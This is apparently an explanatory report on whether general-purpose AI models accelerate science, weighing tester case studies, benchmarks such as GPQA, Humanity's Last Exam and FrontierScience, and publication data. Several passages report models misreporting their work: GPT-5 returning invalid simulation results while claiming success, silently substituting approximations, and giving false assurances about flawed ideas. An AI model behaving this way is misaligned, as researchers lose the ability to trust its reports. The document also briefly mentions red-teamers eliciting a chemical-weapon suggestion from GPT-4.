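# Are general-purpose AI models accelerating science? What demonstrations, benchmarks and laboratory results show

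## What would it mean for AI to accelerate science?

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, learn from very broad data and can do many different tasks. Scientists use them to read the literature, write code, analyse data and draft papers, and increasingly to propose experiments and prove theorems. A model connected to software tools and run in a loop becomes an agent, which can carry out many steps of a job by itself. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day, but it is harder to tell whether this makes science move faster.

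The question goes back to GPT-4. Before releasing it in 2023, OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts to try to break it, a practice called red-teaming. The purpose was safety, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* deals mainly with risks. One tester, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a possible chemical weapon, but he also told the Financial Times (2023) that it would help everyone "do chemistry faster and more accurately". In November 2025, OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) presented case studies from six fields as signs that the model, in expert hands, was already accelerating discovery, but said they were not a systematic sample. A year later, the volume of results had become a worry. Mathematicians were still examining a 166-page result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow when hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts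 came out, according to *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026).

### Acceleration is a comparison

AI accelerates science if reliable new knowledge arrives sooner than it would have without AI. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so every claim of acceleration relies on an estimate of it. The estimate may come from a comparison group or an earlier trend, but often it is just a researcher's guess at how long the work would otherwise have taken.

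OpenAI uses a looser definition, which counts AI as accelerating science if researchers either come up with ideas faster or get from an idea to a tested result faster. New ideas may be wrong, so having them sooner adds little to a field's knowledge until someone tests them.

Accelerating science is different from AI's ability, its use or the volume of output, though public arguments often treat them as the same. The best models beat the average human expert on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But the same report warns that AI developments in science "do not automatically translate into scientific progress", because testing remains slow and expensive. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers and found that 98% of survey respondents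 expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this expectation does not show that discovery has sped up.

The number of papers is the most tempting substitute for a measure of scientific progress because it is easy to count. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that "AI is producing more papers" can refer to at least four different things, each needing its own data. The paper compares the entries in a field's archive list with a counterfactual estimate that removes growth common to the whole archive. Even a perfect estimate of this kind would still only count papers, which can be wrong or trivial.

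### Five steps from ability to progress

Between a capable model and a faster science lie five steps:

1. Ability: the model can do a task.
2. Use: researchers get that performance in their own work.
3. Benefit: the task goes better than it would without AI.
4. Project speed: projects finish sooner.
5. Field progress: the field learns faster.

Suppose a chemist needs a compound to test as a drug, and the reaction that makes it wastes most of the starting material. A general-purpose model suggests a different solvent and a lower temperature.

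To establish ability, a tester would give the model many such reactions, including some with no published answer, run the conditions it suggests and count the successes. A high score can still mislead, because the model may be repeating conditions from its training data and ignoring the chemist's own measurements. That could work for familiar molecules and fail for new ones. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) argues that no single run can settle this, since whether an answer came from the data depends on what the model would have answered given different data. It proposes running the same item again with altered data. The model's answer should change if the altered data support a different answer, and otherwise stay the same. In this case, the tester would swap the yields in the chemist's table of past runs and see whether the recommended solvent changes too.

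Unlike a test question, a chemist's real question is usually incomplete. It may leave out that the solvent was damp, or that the laboratory has none of the suggested catalyst. The chemist also has to recognise a bad suggestion. OpenAI calls effective use of GPT-5 a skill and lists invented citations and plausible but false mechanisms among the model's failings. Evidence on use therefore has to cover what researchers asked in their ordinary work, what they got back and how much of it they threw away. Logs supply part of this evidence, though they rarely record whether a reaction then worked. In a study of more than half a million messages, Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests.

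Suppose a chemist tries a solvent that a model suggested, and the yield doubles. The chemist may credit the model, but a routine screen of two dozen conditions might have found the same solvent within days. People also tend to ask for help when things are going badly, and the attempt after a bad run is often better whatever they change. A randomised comparison deals with both problems. It assigns chemists at random to work with or without the model, and counts the hours spent checking the model's suggestions as part of the working time. The difference in performance between the groups is the uplift.

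A large uplift on one task can nearly vanish inside a project. If the task takes up a share *s* of the project's time, and AI makes it *k* times faster, then the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

provided the tasks run one after another. Let the reaction take two weeks of a fifty-week project. Even if the model cut those two weeks to nothing, the project would still take 48. If the task were half the project, a tenfold speed-up would make the whole about 1.8 times faster. What matters is the bottleneck, the stage that limits how fast the whole can go. Stanford HAI gives the example of drug discovery, where AI can propose candidate molecules in bulk but clinical trials still take years. The formula can understate the gain as well, since a better yield may provide enough material for an experiment that was previously out of reach. Settling the matter takes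 start and finish dates for comparable projects with and without AI, which are hard to collect because projects last years and no two are alike.

Even if the project finishes early, the field learns sooner only if the result is right, other researchers use it, and no rival group was about to publish the same thing. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes one way that faster projects can fail to speed up a field. The published record omits many null results. A model that draws on this record will propose what the record favours, and its output then becomes part of the record that the next model uses, so mistakes can multiply faster than people correct them. The chemist's model has a version of this problem from the start if papers seldom report failed solvents. Only comparisons across whole fields, or across large groups of research topics, can show that a field is learning faster. Some of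 the best evidence of that kind concerns a different sort of AI.

### General-purpose and specialised models

AlphaFold is a specialised model, meaning one built for a single scientific task. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. About five decades of such work had produced roughly 130,000 unique structures. Google DeepMind released the second version of AlphaFold in 2021 and has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

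AlphaFold 2 is the strongest candidate for an AI system that has accelerated science, but even its success at some of the five steps does not establish success at the others. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit experimental protein structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline of structural biologists. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked at every structure in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, and found the rate of experimental work almost unchanged. Both findings can be true. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers, but the laboratories quickest to adopt AlphaFold may still have been about to produce more anyway. AlphaFold's developer, Google DeepMind (2025), cites their result as an independent analysis, but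 the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, acknowledges DeepMind's support for the work.

The flat total also doesn't prove that the field stood still, because a biologist can learn from a good prediction without depositing anything. Hill and Stein looked for such effects by comparing proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one, for which the predictions added little. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to the rest. Early-stage drug research showed no similar shift over three years, though those data are noisy. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) likewise found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release. These results are good evidence that attention moved to neglected proteins, but a relative increase doesn't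 by itself show that biologists as a whole now learn faster.

Probably little of this carries over to GPT, Claude or Gemini. Protein structure prediction had a sharp definition, decades of experimental data to learn from and, since 1994, a regular competition that compared methods. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can unlock progress when people apply it to a bottleneck of that kind. A general-purpose model helps with many loosely defined tasks, and it is often unclear which of them, if any, is holding a project up. Codreanu and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as complements, with scientists using general-purpose models for analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised ones for predictions and data within a single domain. AlphaFold's success is therefore not evidence that GPT-5 speeds up research, and its limits do not count against GPT-5, which might help at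 the stages AlphaFold does not address.

### The optimists and the sceptics

The most ambitious argument for acceleration comes from the economics of innovation. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing" because it gave breeders a technique for producing new varieties suited to many localities, which was far more valuable than any single variety. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, argue that machine learning may belong in the same class. They also discuss lenses, which made spectacles possible and later, in microscopes and telescopes, opened up new fields of research. Another of their examples, a genetically engineered research mouse called the OncoMouse, changed biomedical research but had no use in aerospace. AI might change how research is done in almost every field. If it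 does, Codreanu and colleagues note, the result would be a lasting increase in productivity growth. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern wrote about neural networks before ChatGPT existed, so applying their argument to today's general-purpose models extends it.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that much of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that the rate could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented researchers. Amodei gives three reasons: the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck; some discoveries came decades later than they could have; and many are independent, so researchers can work on them in parallel. The argument assumes a hypothetical AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and Amodei grants that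 cells, animals and clinical trials would still set limits. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) adds that AI can search far larger spaces of possible theories than people can, which would broaden science as well as speed it up. James Manyika of Google is also optimistic in *Introductory Notes* (2026), but concedes that the announced advances have included overstatement, false claims and outright failures. Amodei and Manyika both work for companies that sell these models.

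In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that AI could hold science back. They write that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, held constant or slowed. One explanation is that scientists can read only so much, so when too many papers appear, they turn to work that is already famous and overlook what is new. Producing papers faster would then be like adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth causes the jam. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to errors that machine learning had already introduced into more than 600 papers across 30 fields. They warn that accurate prediction can come without explanation, as when Earth-centred astronomy predicted the motions of the planets very well. Their submission to two US senators, *Response to ASAP Request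 for Information* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025), advised against further incentives for scientists to adopt AI.

Others share the concern about understanding. In the abstract of a 2024 *Nature* paper, Messeri and Crockett warned of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less" (quoted in Mind Matters, *If AI Speeds Up Science, Does It Risk Squashing Some Parts?*, 2024). *The Socratic PAUSE* argues that even a formally valid deduction leaves open questions that people have to judge and take responsibility for.

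The sceptics' argument is weakest on measurement. Under one well-known index, which uses citation patterns to measure how far a paper disrupts earlier work, AlphaFold counts as not disruptive, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Their argument is also compatible with individual scientists saving a lot of time, so evidence of such savings doesn't refute it. The two camps disagree mostly about what science is short of. If it is short of skilled thinking, AI that supplies more should speed up research until experiments become the limit. If it is short of attention and checking, extra output adds to the backlog of work waiting to be read and verified. The answer may differ between mathematics, where a computer can check some proofs line by line, and biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

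### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it consists of | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' reports | Accounts of single uses, with no comparison group | A model helped at least once | How often it failed |
| Benchmarks | Fixed tasks with a scoring rule | Ability | Performance in real work |
| Whole-project tests | An agent attempts a project from start to finish | Ability over many steps | Value of the result to a field |
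| Laboratory demonstrations | A model plans or runs physical experiments | Ability to work with equipment | Speed compared with skilled staff |
| Tested hypotheses | Experiments on ideas that a model proposed | Some of the ideas hold up | Whether people would have had them anyway |
| Proofs | New mathematical results, some of them computer-checked | Reliable new knowledge | How much sooner it came |
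| Randomised trials | People work with or without AI, by lot | Benefit on a task | Effect on whole projects |
| Surveys and usage logs | Scientists' answers and messages | Use, and the time people think they save | Time they really save |
| Publication data | Counts of papers, citations and other outputs | Changes across a field | Cause of the change, and reliability of the work |

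## What do reports from early testers show?

The first accounts of what a new model can do in science usually come from early testers. Some are red-teamers, like the experts who looked for flaws in GPT-4. Others are researchers selected for a company's early-access programme. They use a model or tool in their own work, and the company gets feedback and often publicity in return.

OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 in August 2022. According to the system card in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company chose people with experience in areas such as chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and law, and repeated the testing as it added safeguards. Most of the testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledges that its selection probably influenced what they looked for.

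Red-teamers look for the most that anyone can get out of a model, so OpenAI warns that the examples in the card are "cherry picked" and that the model did not produce them from a bare request. If one prompt in a hundred produces usable instructions for a weapon, the model is dangerous even if the other 99 fail. But for a working chemist, sorting through 99 bad suggestions to find the good one may take longer than working without the model.

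One chemistry tester connected GPT-4 to five tools: a literature search, a molecule lookup, a web search, a chemical synthesis planner and a check on whether a supplier sold a given compound. Starting from a leukaemia drug, this system found similar compounds that were for sale, and the tester tried to buy one. Coscientist, an agent that also ran reactions on laboratory equipment, followed later in 2023. Other testers compared GPT-4 with search engines on the same weapons-related questions. Research took less time with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. However, the testers chose the questions themselves, and the card gives no average time saving. GPT-4 was also more likely to give vague or wrong answers when testers asked for instructions with many steps, and they could not get it to design a new biochemical substance.

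### GPT-5 in expert hands

The form of the evidence has changed little since GPT-4, which is long out of date. The fullest collection of reports is *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's November 2025 announcement. In most of its 13 case studies, researchers describe their own sessions with the model, often linking to the transcript. Many used GPT-5 Pro, a version that reasons for longer before answering.

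The biology case comes from Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at The Jackson Laboratory. In 2022 his group grew human T cells, a type of immune cell, either with little glucose or with deoxyglucose, a look-alike that blocks the cell's use of glucose. Both treatments cut the cells' energy supply, so the group expected similar results. Instead, deoxyglucose produced far more Th17 cells, which promote inflammation, and the effect was still present two weeks after the group had washed the chemical out. Unutmaz gave GPT-5 Pro a chart of the results and a detailed list of questions. After 17 minutes, it suggested that the main cause was deoxyglucose's disruption of the sugar chains that cells attach to many proteins, rather than the lack of energy. One of these proteins is the receptor for IL-2, a signal that normally holds Th17 cells back. Nobody in the group had thought of this explanation. To test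 it, the model proposed adding mannose, a sugar that restores the chains without restoring the energy supply, to see whether the effect went away.

The effect does go away with mannose, but the group already knew that. They had done the mannose experiment weeks after the original one and described it in a preprint, which Unutmaz concedes GPT-5 Pro may have known about. OpenAI nonetheless announced that GPT-5 had "suggested an experiment that proved it". Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes* reported more accurately that the explanation matched results the lab had already confirmed. The mannose result supports only the part of the explanation about sugar chains. When the paper came out, the group had not yet done the IL-2 experiments that GPT-5 Pro proposed.

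Unutmaz then tested GPT-5 Pro on a result that the lab had never published, so the model could not have found it online. He asked how deoxyglucose would affect T cells engineered to attack lymphoma, and the model correctly predicted that they would kill more cancer cells. The right answer is less surprising than it sounds, because killing could only go up, go down or stay the same, and the conversation had already covered how deoxyglucose lowers two molecules that restrain T cells. The lab had already done this experiment too, so the prediction saved no work.

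Unutmaz writes that the model compressed "months of reasoning into minutes". OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped immunologist Derya Unutmaz solve a 3-year-old mystery* (2026) reports that his group had shelved the experiment and moved on to more urgent work, so the three years in the title were not all spent working on the problem.

One of the paper's four new mathematical results concerns Erdős problem 848. The problem is to find how large a set of whole numbers from 1 to *N* can be if *ab* + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime for any two members *a* and *b*, including when *a* = *b*. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 form one such set, because multiplying any two of them and adding 1 gives a multiple of 25, which is 5². This set contains about 4% of the numbers from 1 to *N*. In 1992 Paul Erdős asked for a proof that no such set can be larger once *N* is large enough.

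The first step came from Wouter van Doorn, who had pointed out on an online forum that *a*² + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime for every *a* in the set. This caps the set at about 10.5% of the numbers. Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University then gave GPT-5 Pro a prompt that drew on another forum comment, by Stijn Cambie, and suggested what kind of argument might lower the cap. The model's new idea was to suppose that the set contains even one number *b* whose remainder on division by 25 is neither 7 nor 18 (18 works as well as 7). For every member *a* that does fit the pattern, *ab* + 1 must still be divisible by the square of a prime, but that square can no longer be 25. About 63% of the numbers that fit the pattern fail this condition and so can't be in the set, which lowers the cap to about 5.5%.

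GPT-5 Pro's attempts to finish the proof from there contained numerous errors. The mathematicians noticed that if *b* is even, the square can't be 4 either, which lowers the cap to 3.8%. That is less than the 4% already achieved, so the largest sets contain no even misfit. Further cases rule out odd misfits. Sawhney and co-author Mark Sellke describe the model's contribution as a key step "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". The proof is good evidence that GPT-5 Pro can have a useful idea, but weaker evidence that it sped up the work, because the problem was already under discussion on the forum and nobody can tell whether the participants were a week or ten years from an answer.

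The largest estimate of time saved comes from Brian Spears, a fusion physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Spears wanted a simplified simulation of how burning fusion fuel ignites the cold fuel around it, to find out which density profile at the boundary lets the burn spread fastest. GPT-5 wrote the equations and the code, and later a theoretical explanation. Spears supplied the question and spent hours steering the simulation towards conditions where anything interesting happened, while the model returned noisy or invalid results and reported success. The work took about six hours. Spears guesses that it would otherwise have taken him a month or two with two good postdocs, and describes this as six person-months reduced to six person-hours, "a factor of 1000". But a month or two for Spears and two postdocs is three to six person-months, and a person-month is about 160 working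 hours, so his guess implies a factor of 80 to 160.

Even that estimate assumes that the six hours of work produced what the postdocs would have produced. The paper describes a simulation in which particles from the fusion reactions carry heat some distance before depositing it, and the theory that Spears used as a check relies on this. The code printed with the paper defines that distance but never uses it, and deposits the heat where the reactions occur. A fuller version of the code may have produced the published results. Spears warns that the AI model "silently swaps out" detailed calculations for approximations, and the estimate should include the time it takes to catch such swaps.

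Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, was more restrained. GPT-5 took 22 seconds to prove that a certain set of functions had a property he needed, saving him perhaps one to three hours. A research student then pointed out that the set was too narrow to be useful because it contained only multiples of a single function. After more exchanges with the model and the students, Gowers had made real progress, but he had not yet seen a model make a decisive contribution. When given sketchy ideas, GPT-5 tended to produce false assurances that they worked. The Decoder interpreted the whole paper similarly, concluding that the core ideas still came from people.

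### The gluon formula and Claude Science

Three months later, a model did supply the central formula of a physics paper. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) is about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to collide and produce others. Each gluon has a helicity, either plus or minus. By a standard argument, if one gluon is minus and the rest are plus, the amplitude is zero at the simplest level of calculation, except when there are only three gluons. The argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way, which is mathematically possible but not for real momenta in ordinary space-time.

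The physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons, where the expression had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro then conjectured a simple formula for any number of gluons in one part of this special regime, where the amplitude, apart from standard factors, is always 1, −1 or 0. An internal OpenAI model proved the formula, and the authors checked it by hand. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) credits the work in the same way. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, calls the formula "a genuinely new result" but asks how far the method generalises.

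*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, within about a month. By August, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) had included the exception in its account of why these amplitudes otherwise vanish. These follow-up papers are stronger evidence of progress in the field than anything in the GPT-5 paper. We can still only guess how much time the model saved, because a physicist might have spotted the pattern in the six-gluon case within days or not at all.

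On 30 June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Science, a research assistant that connects its models to scientific databases and software. Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* reports the views of three scientists, two of whom had early access from Anthropic. The neuroscientist Stephen Francis found that the tool often listed the same three next steps that Francis had in mind, plus a couple more. Some were dead ends, but the team got through them faster. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute used it to write literature reviews far more quickly than people could, but had to check them carefully for mistakes. The tool could not read papers behind paywalls and was weak at judging the quality of a study. It also refused to answer some of Francis's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours, on biosecurity grounds. All three scientists plan to keep using it, but none of them gave a measurement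 of the time it saved.

### How many attempts lie behind a success?

If a company publishes 20 striking successes, readers can't tell from the reports whether they came from 1,000 attempts (a 2% success rate) or 25 attempts (an 80% success rate).

The difference decides whether the model saves time at all. Let each attempt cost a researcher one hour, including the checking, and let each success save ten. Either way, the successes save 200 hours. With 25 attempts the researchers end up 175 hours ahead, and with 1,000 attempts they end up 800 hours behind. They break even when

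success rate = time per attempt / time saved per success

which is 10% here. If a computer can reject bad proofs in seconds, a 2% rate may be plenty. If testing each suggestion means growing cells for two weeks, most of them have to be right, unless a success saves months.

Bubeck and colleagues give parts of this count, which is more than most case reports do. Their proof about patterns in tree-shaped networks came after the same set-up had failed on a few Erdős problems. Another success, on inferring how a network grew, came on the first problem of its kind that they tried. They also had GPT-5 search the literature for solutions to all of the nearly 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and found published solutions to ten. Most of the others probably have no published solution, so the search didn't fail on those. A fair success rate would be the share of forgotten solutions that the search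 found, but nobody knows how many there are.

### Hints, known answers and hindsight

In several of the case studies, the tester already knew the answer. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, had recently found the symmetries of an equation about black holes by hand, and he asked GPT-5 Pro to find them. The model's first answer was that there were none. Lupsasca then gave it an easier version of the equation, without the black hole. After solving that, it found the right symmetries within 18 minutes. Someone who didn't know the answer might have believed the first one and stopped.

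Testers sometimes don't know that a model's result has already been published. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, were excited when GPT-5 proved half of a result they had wondered about for years. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the full result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof for that half. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon. Its proof added nothing new to the field, though it could still have saved the two researchers time by finding Alon's paper.

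Estimates of time saved are the least reliable part of these reports. Testers make them after seeing the solution, and often know how long the work took only with the model or only without it. Robert Scherrer, a physicist at Vanderbilt, knew both times. He had spent about six months on an integral from the theory of cosmic strings and solved it only for even values of a parameter. GPT-5 Pro solved it for odd values in 40 minutes. But an earlier run had hung for several hours before Scherrer stopped it, and the second prompt pointed the model to his published solution for even values, so the model started with a partial solution that Scherrer didn't have when he began.

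Half of the paper's 14 authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of the gluon paper's five authors have ties to the company. These ties matter little for the proofs, which anyone can check, but more for judgements that outsiders can't check, such as how hard an insight was or how long a postdoc would have taken.

Defenders of case reports can argue that one verified success proves a result is possible, however many failures came before it, and that what one model can barely do tends to become routine for later ones. The record since 2025 supports this. In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on the safe step size for a common optimisation method, and the model improved the bound from 1/*L* to 1.5/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the slope can change. The paper's second version had already reached the best possible value, 1.75/*L*. By November,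 OpenAI's internal models could derive 1.75/*L* without seeing the paper. Gowers's judgement that a model was unlikely to have the main idea for a difficult problem also soon became outdated. A year later, mathematicians had hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts to examine.

So these reports are a fairly good guide to what models will soon do regularly. Tests that fix the problems in advance, such as First Proof in mathematics, can show when that has happened. Whether the ability speeds up research is a separate matter, and a case report can help to settle it only if it discloses:

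- how many problems and runs the tester tried, including abandoned ones, and why this one made it into print
- the full prompts, the model version and any added software (the tree and network proofs used a special set-up built around GPT-5, so a reader with ordinary access may not be able to repeat them)
- whether the tester knew the answer, and what a search for earlier publications found
- any pay, early access or other support from the company
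- the hours that people spent on prompting, checking and repairs, next to an estimate of the time needed without AI, written down before the session began

An estimate made in advance would not depend on how impressed the tester was by the answer. It could still be wrong, since people in randomised trials have misjudged even how much time they had just saved.

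## What do science benchmarks measure?

A benchmark records how often a model fails, which testers' reports usually leave out. Its tasks are fixed, so a score of 80% means that the model failed one in five. Experts write the questions, other experts check them, and the organisers decide what counts as a correct answer. The scoring rule limits the kind of question they can use, because a computer can mark a multiple-choice answer instantly, but a page of scientific argument needs a grader with some judgement.

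### Closed questions

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions that experts with PhDs wrote to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search gives little help. When it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%, compared with about 70% for human experts and 25% for guessing among the four options. Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). In June 2026 CodingFleet listed four leading models with scores between 91% and 95% on GPQA Diamond, the subset that companies usually report. Because these scores are so close to the maximum, GPQA can hardly show whether the next model is better.

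The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam to be much harder. Its 2,500 questions cover more than 100 subjects, including mathematics and the humanities. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed them and competed for a share of $500,000, according to Epoch AI. Scale AI also used AI search tools to find questions whose answers were easy to look up, and removed them.

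In early 2025 the best model that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested for *Humanity's Last Exam* answered 8% of the questions correctly, and the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. GPT-5.2 had reached 34.5% by December (Buntz 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*), and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). Fable 5.2 had tools such as web search, which the first models did not, but tools probably explain only a small part of the rise. The previous version scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them (Anthropic, *Made with Fable 5.1*).

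FrontierScience, which OpenAI released in December 2025, also has a closed-ended part, written by former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads. In one of its biology questions, researchers treat human cells with a drug that blocks a DNA-untwisting enzyme. The RNA from one gene is then about 2,000 bases long, instead of the 2,300 predicted from the DNA sequence. When they add a second drug, which loosens the DNA's packing, most of the RNA is full length again. The model has to name the process that mainly controls how the cell splices this RNA. The answer is the speed of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, since the first drug slows that enzyme down and the second lets it speed up. A grader only has to compare the model's answer with the one in the key.

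### Answers marked by rubric

The other part of FrontierScience consists of research questions. Each is a task a scientist might need to do during a project, and should take at least three to five hours. One is about phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped dye molecules. The answer must explain how altering certain nitrogen atoms in the ring changes how the dye absorbs light and reacts, and how chemists can make those alterations.

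This question can't be answered in a single phrase, so the rubric divides ten points among the things a good answer should contain. One point is for explaining that the traditional method forms all the links in the ring at once, which gives chemists little control over them. An answer that mentions the method's limits only in general terms gets half of that point. A score of seven or more counts as a success.

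*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 succeeded on 77% of the olympiad questions but only 25% of the research questions. Its research score was 18% when it spent less time reasoning. In mid-2026, Meta's Muse Spark had a research score of 38.3%. It is the only model on LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* leaderboard, so stronger models may well do better.

These scores are less reliable than scores on closed questions. GPT-5 marks the answers, including its own, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how good a judge it is. An answer also gets no credit for a good point that the rubric's author didn't think of. Only 60 of the research questions are public, and a different 60 of the same kind could easily shift a score by several points. The scientists also discarded or changed questions on which OpenAI's models did well, which probably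 makes the set harder for those models than for others. Wang and colleagues did not test human researchers, so we don't know how a score of 25% compares with theirs. It might be poor for a chemist in the right speciality and very good for one in a neighbouring field.

### Questions from real projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its questions on research projects. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics chose projects that interested them and broke these down into 43 recurring kinds of task. They then assembled 1,125 questions about those tasks to form the Scientific Discovery Evaluation. The best model in each field scored between 60% and 75%, and these models were all from 2025. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond.

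The scores behind these averages vary widely. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a target molecule to simpler ones that chemists can buy or make. It scored only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, in which each signal depends on an atom's surroundings. In one NMR question, the unknown compound has 13 carbon atoms, 12 hydrogens, one oxygen and one selenium. The signals show three hydrogens on a carbon attached to oxygen, a benzene ring with attachments at opposite corners, and a second ring with five hydrogens, so the selenium atom must join the two rings.

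Part of the gap between 0.85 on retrosynthesis and 0.23 on NMR comes from the format. The retrosynthesis questions are multiple choice, and in the published example the model has to pick the worst of four possible steps. For NMR it has to write out the whole structure, and its score is the similarity between that structure and the right one, from 0 to 1. Since wrong structures can earn partial credit, GPT-5 solved at most 23% of the NMR questions and probably fewer. The samples are also small, with 48 questions on retrosynthesis and 31 on NMR.

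Some of the questions are also less close to research than the design suggests. Song and colleagues generated many of the questions from existing databases, and 140 are true-or-false questions about whether a chemical is flammable or toxic to inhale.

The team also tested models on eight whole projects, scoring each proposal with computer programs instead of experiments. In one project, the models had to find equations that describe how physical systems move. GPT-5's equations met a strict accuracy target for 55% of the systems, compared with 14% for PySR, a leading conventional program.

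Scores on the questions did not reliably predict success on the projects. The models that did well on retrosynthesis questions struggled to plan valid multi-step routes and did no better than older specialised software. GPT-5 and two rivals did badly on questions about transition metal complexes (molecules built around a metal atom). Yet when asked to search 1.37 million of these for the one with the highest value of a certain electrical property, each model found it within 100 suggestions.

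Song and colleagues thought progress on such tasks was slowing. GPT-5 was only slightly better than OpenAI's earlier model o3, and letting it reason for longer added little. Results from 2026 make a general plateau look unlikely. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark for agents, Anthropic reports scores of 24.7% for Claude Fable 5, 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. This is a different test, so it doesn't show how these models would do on NMR spectra.

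### Errors in the key and leaked answers

A score can be wrong because the answer key is wrong. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam with help from AI models. They accepted 668 as published, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. On the corrected version, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average. The gain was 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those items, they make up roughly a quarter of the exam, and most of the other repairs made little difference to scores.

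A model that got everything right would then fall well short of 100% on the original exam, so 74.2% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. However, some of the corrected answers may be biased towards those that models already gave. Zhai and colleagues, who work for the model developer Alibaba, used models' answers to help find mistakes, although experts made the final decisions.

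Leakage, by contrast, can raise scores, because a model whose training data include a benchmark's questions and answers may answer from memory. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-SRBench* that many tests of equation discovery use well-known equations, which a model can recall without analysing the data. Their own benchmark uses unfamiliar equations, and Song and colleagues took the systems for their equation project from it.

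OpenAI keeps most of FrontierScience's 700 or so questions secret for the same reason. If a model does much better on the public questions than on secret ones of similar difficulty, it has probably seen the public ones. Mistakes in an answer key can also help expose leakage, because a model that works out its own answer will rarely make the same mistake.

### The case for benchmarks

Even a flawed benchmark counts every question towards the score, including those the model gets wrong. Other people can repeat the test, and giving the same questions to successive models shows how scores change over time.

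The trend is more trustworthy than any single score. Errors in the answer key counted against good models in both 2025 and 2026, so they can't explain the rise on Humanity's Last Exam from 8% to 74.2% in less than two years. Leaked questions might explain some of it, but models also improved on questions they could not have found online. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o scored 12% on the olympiad part of FrontierScience and GPT-5.2 scored 77%. Both models came out before OpenAI published the questions.

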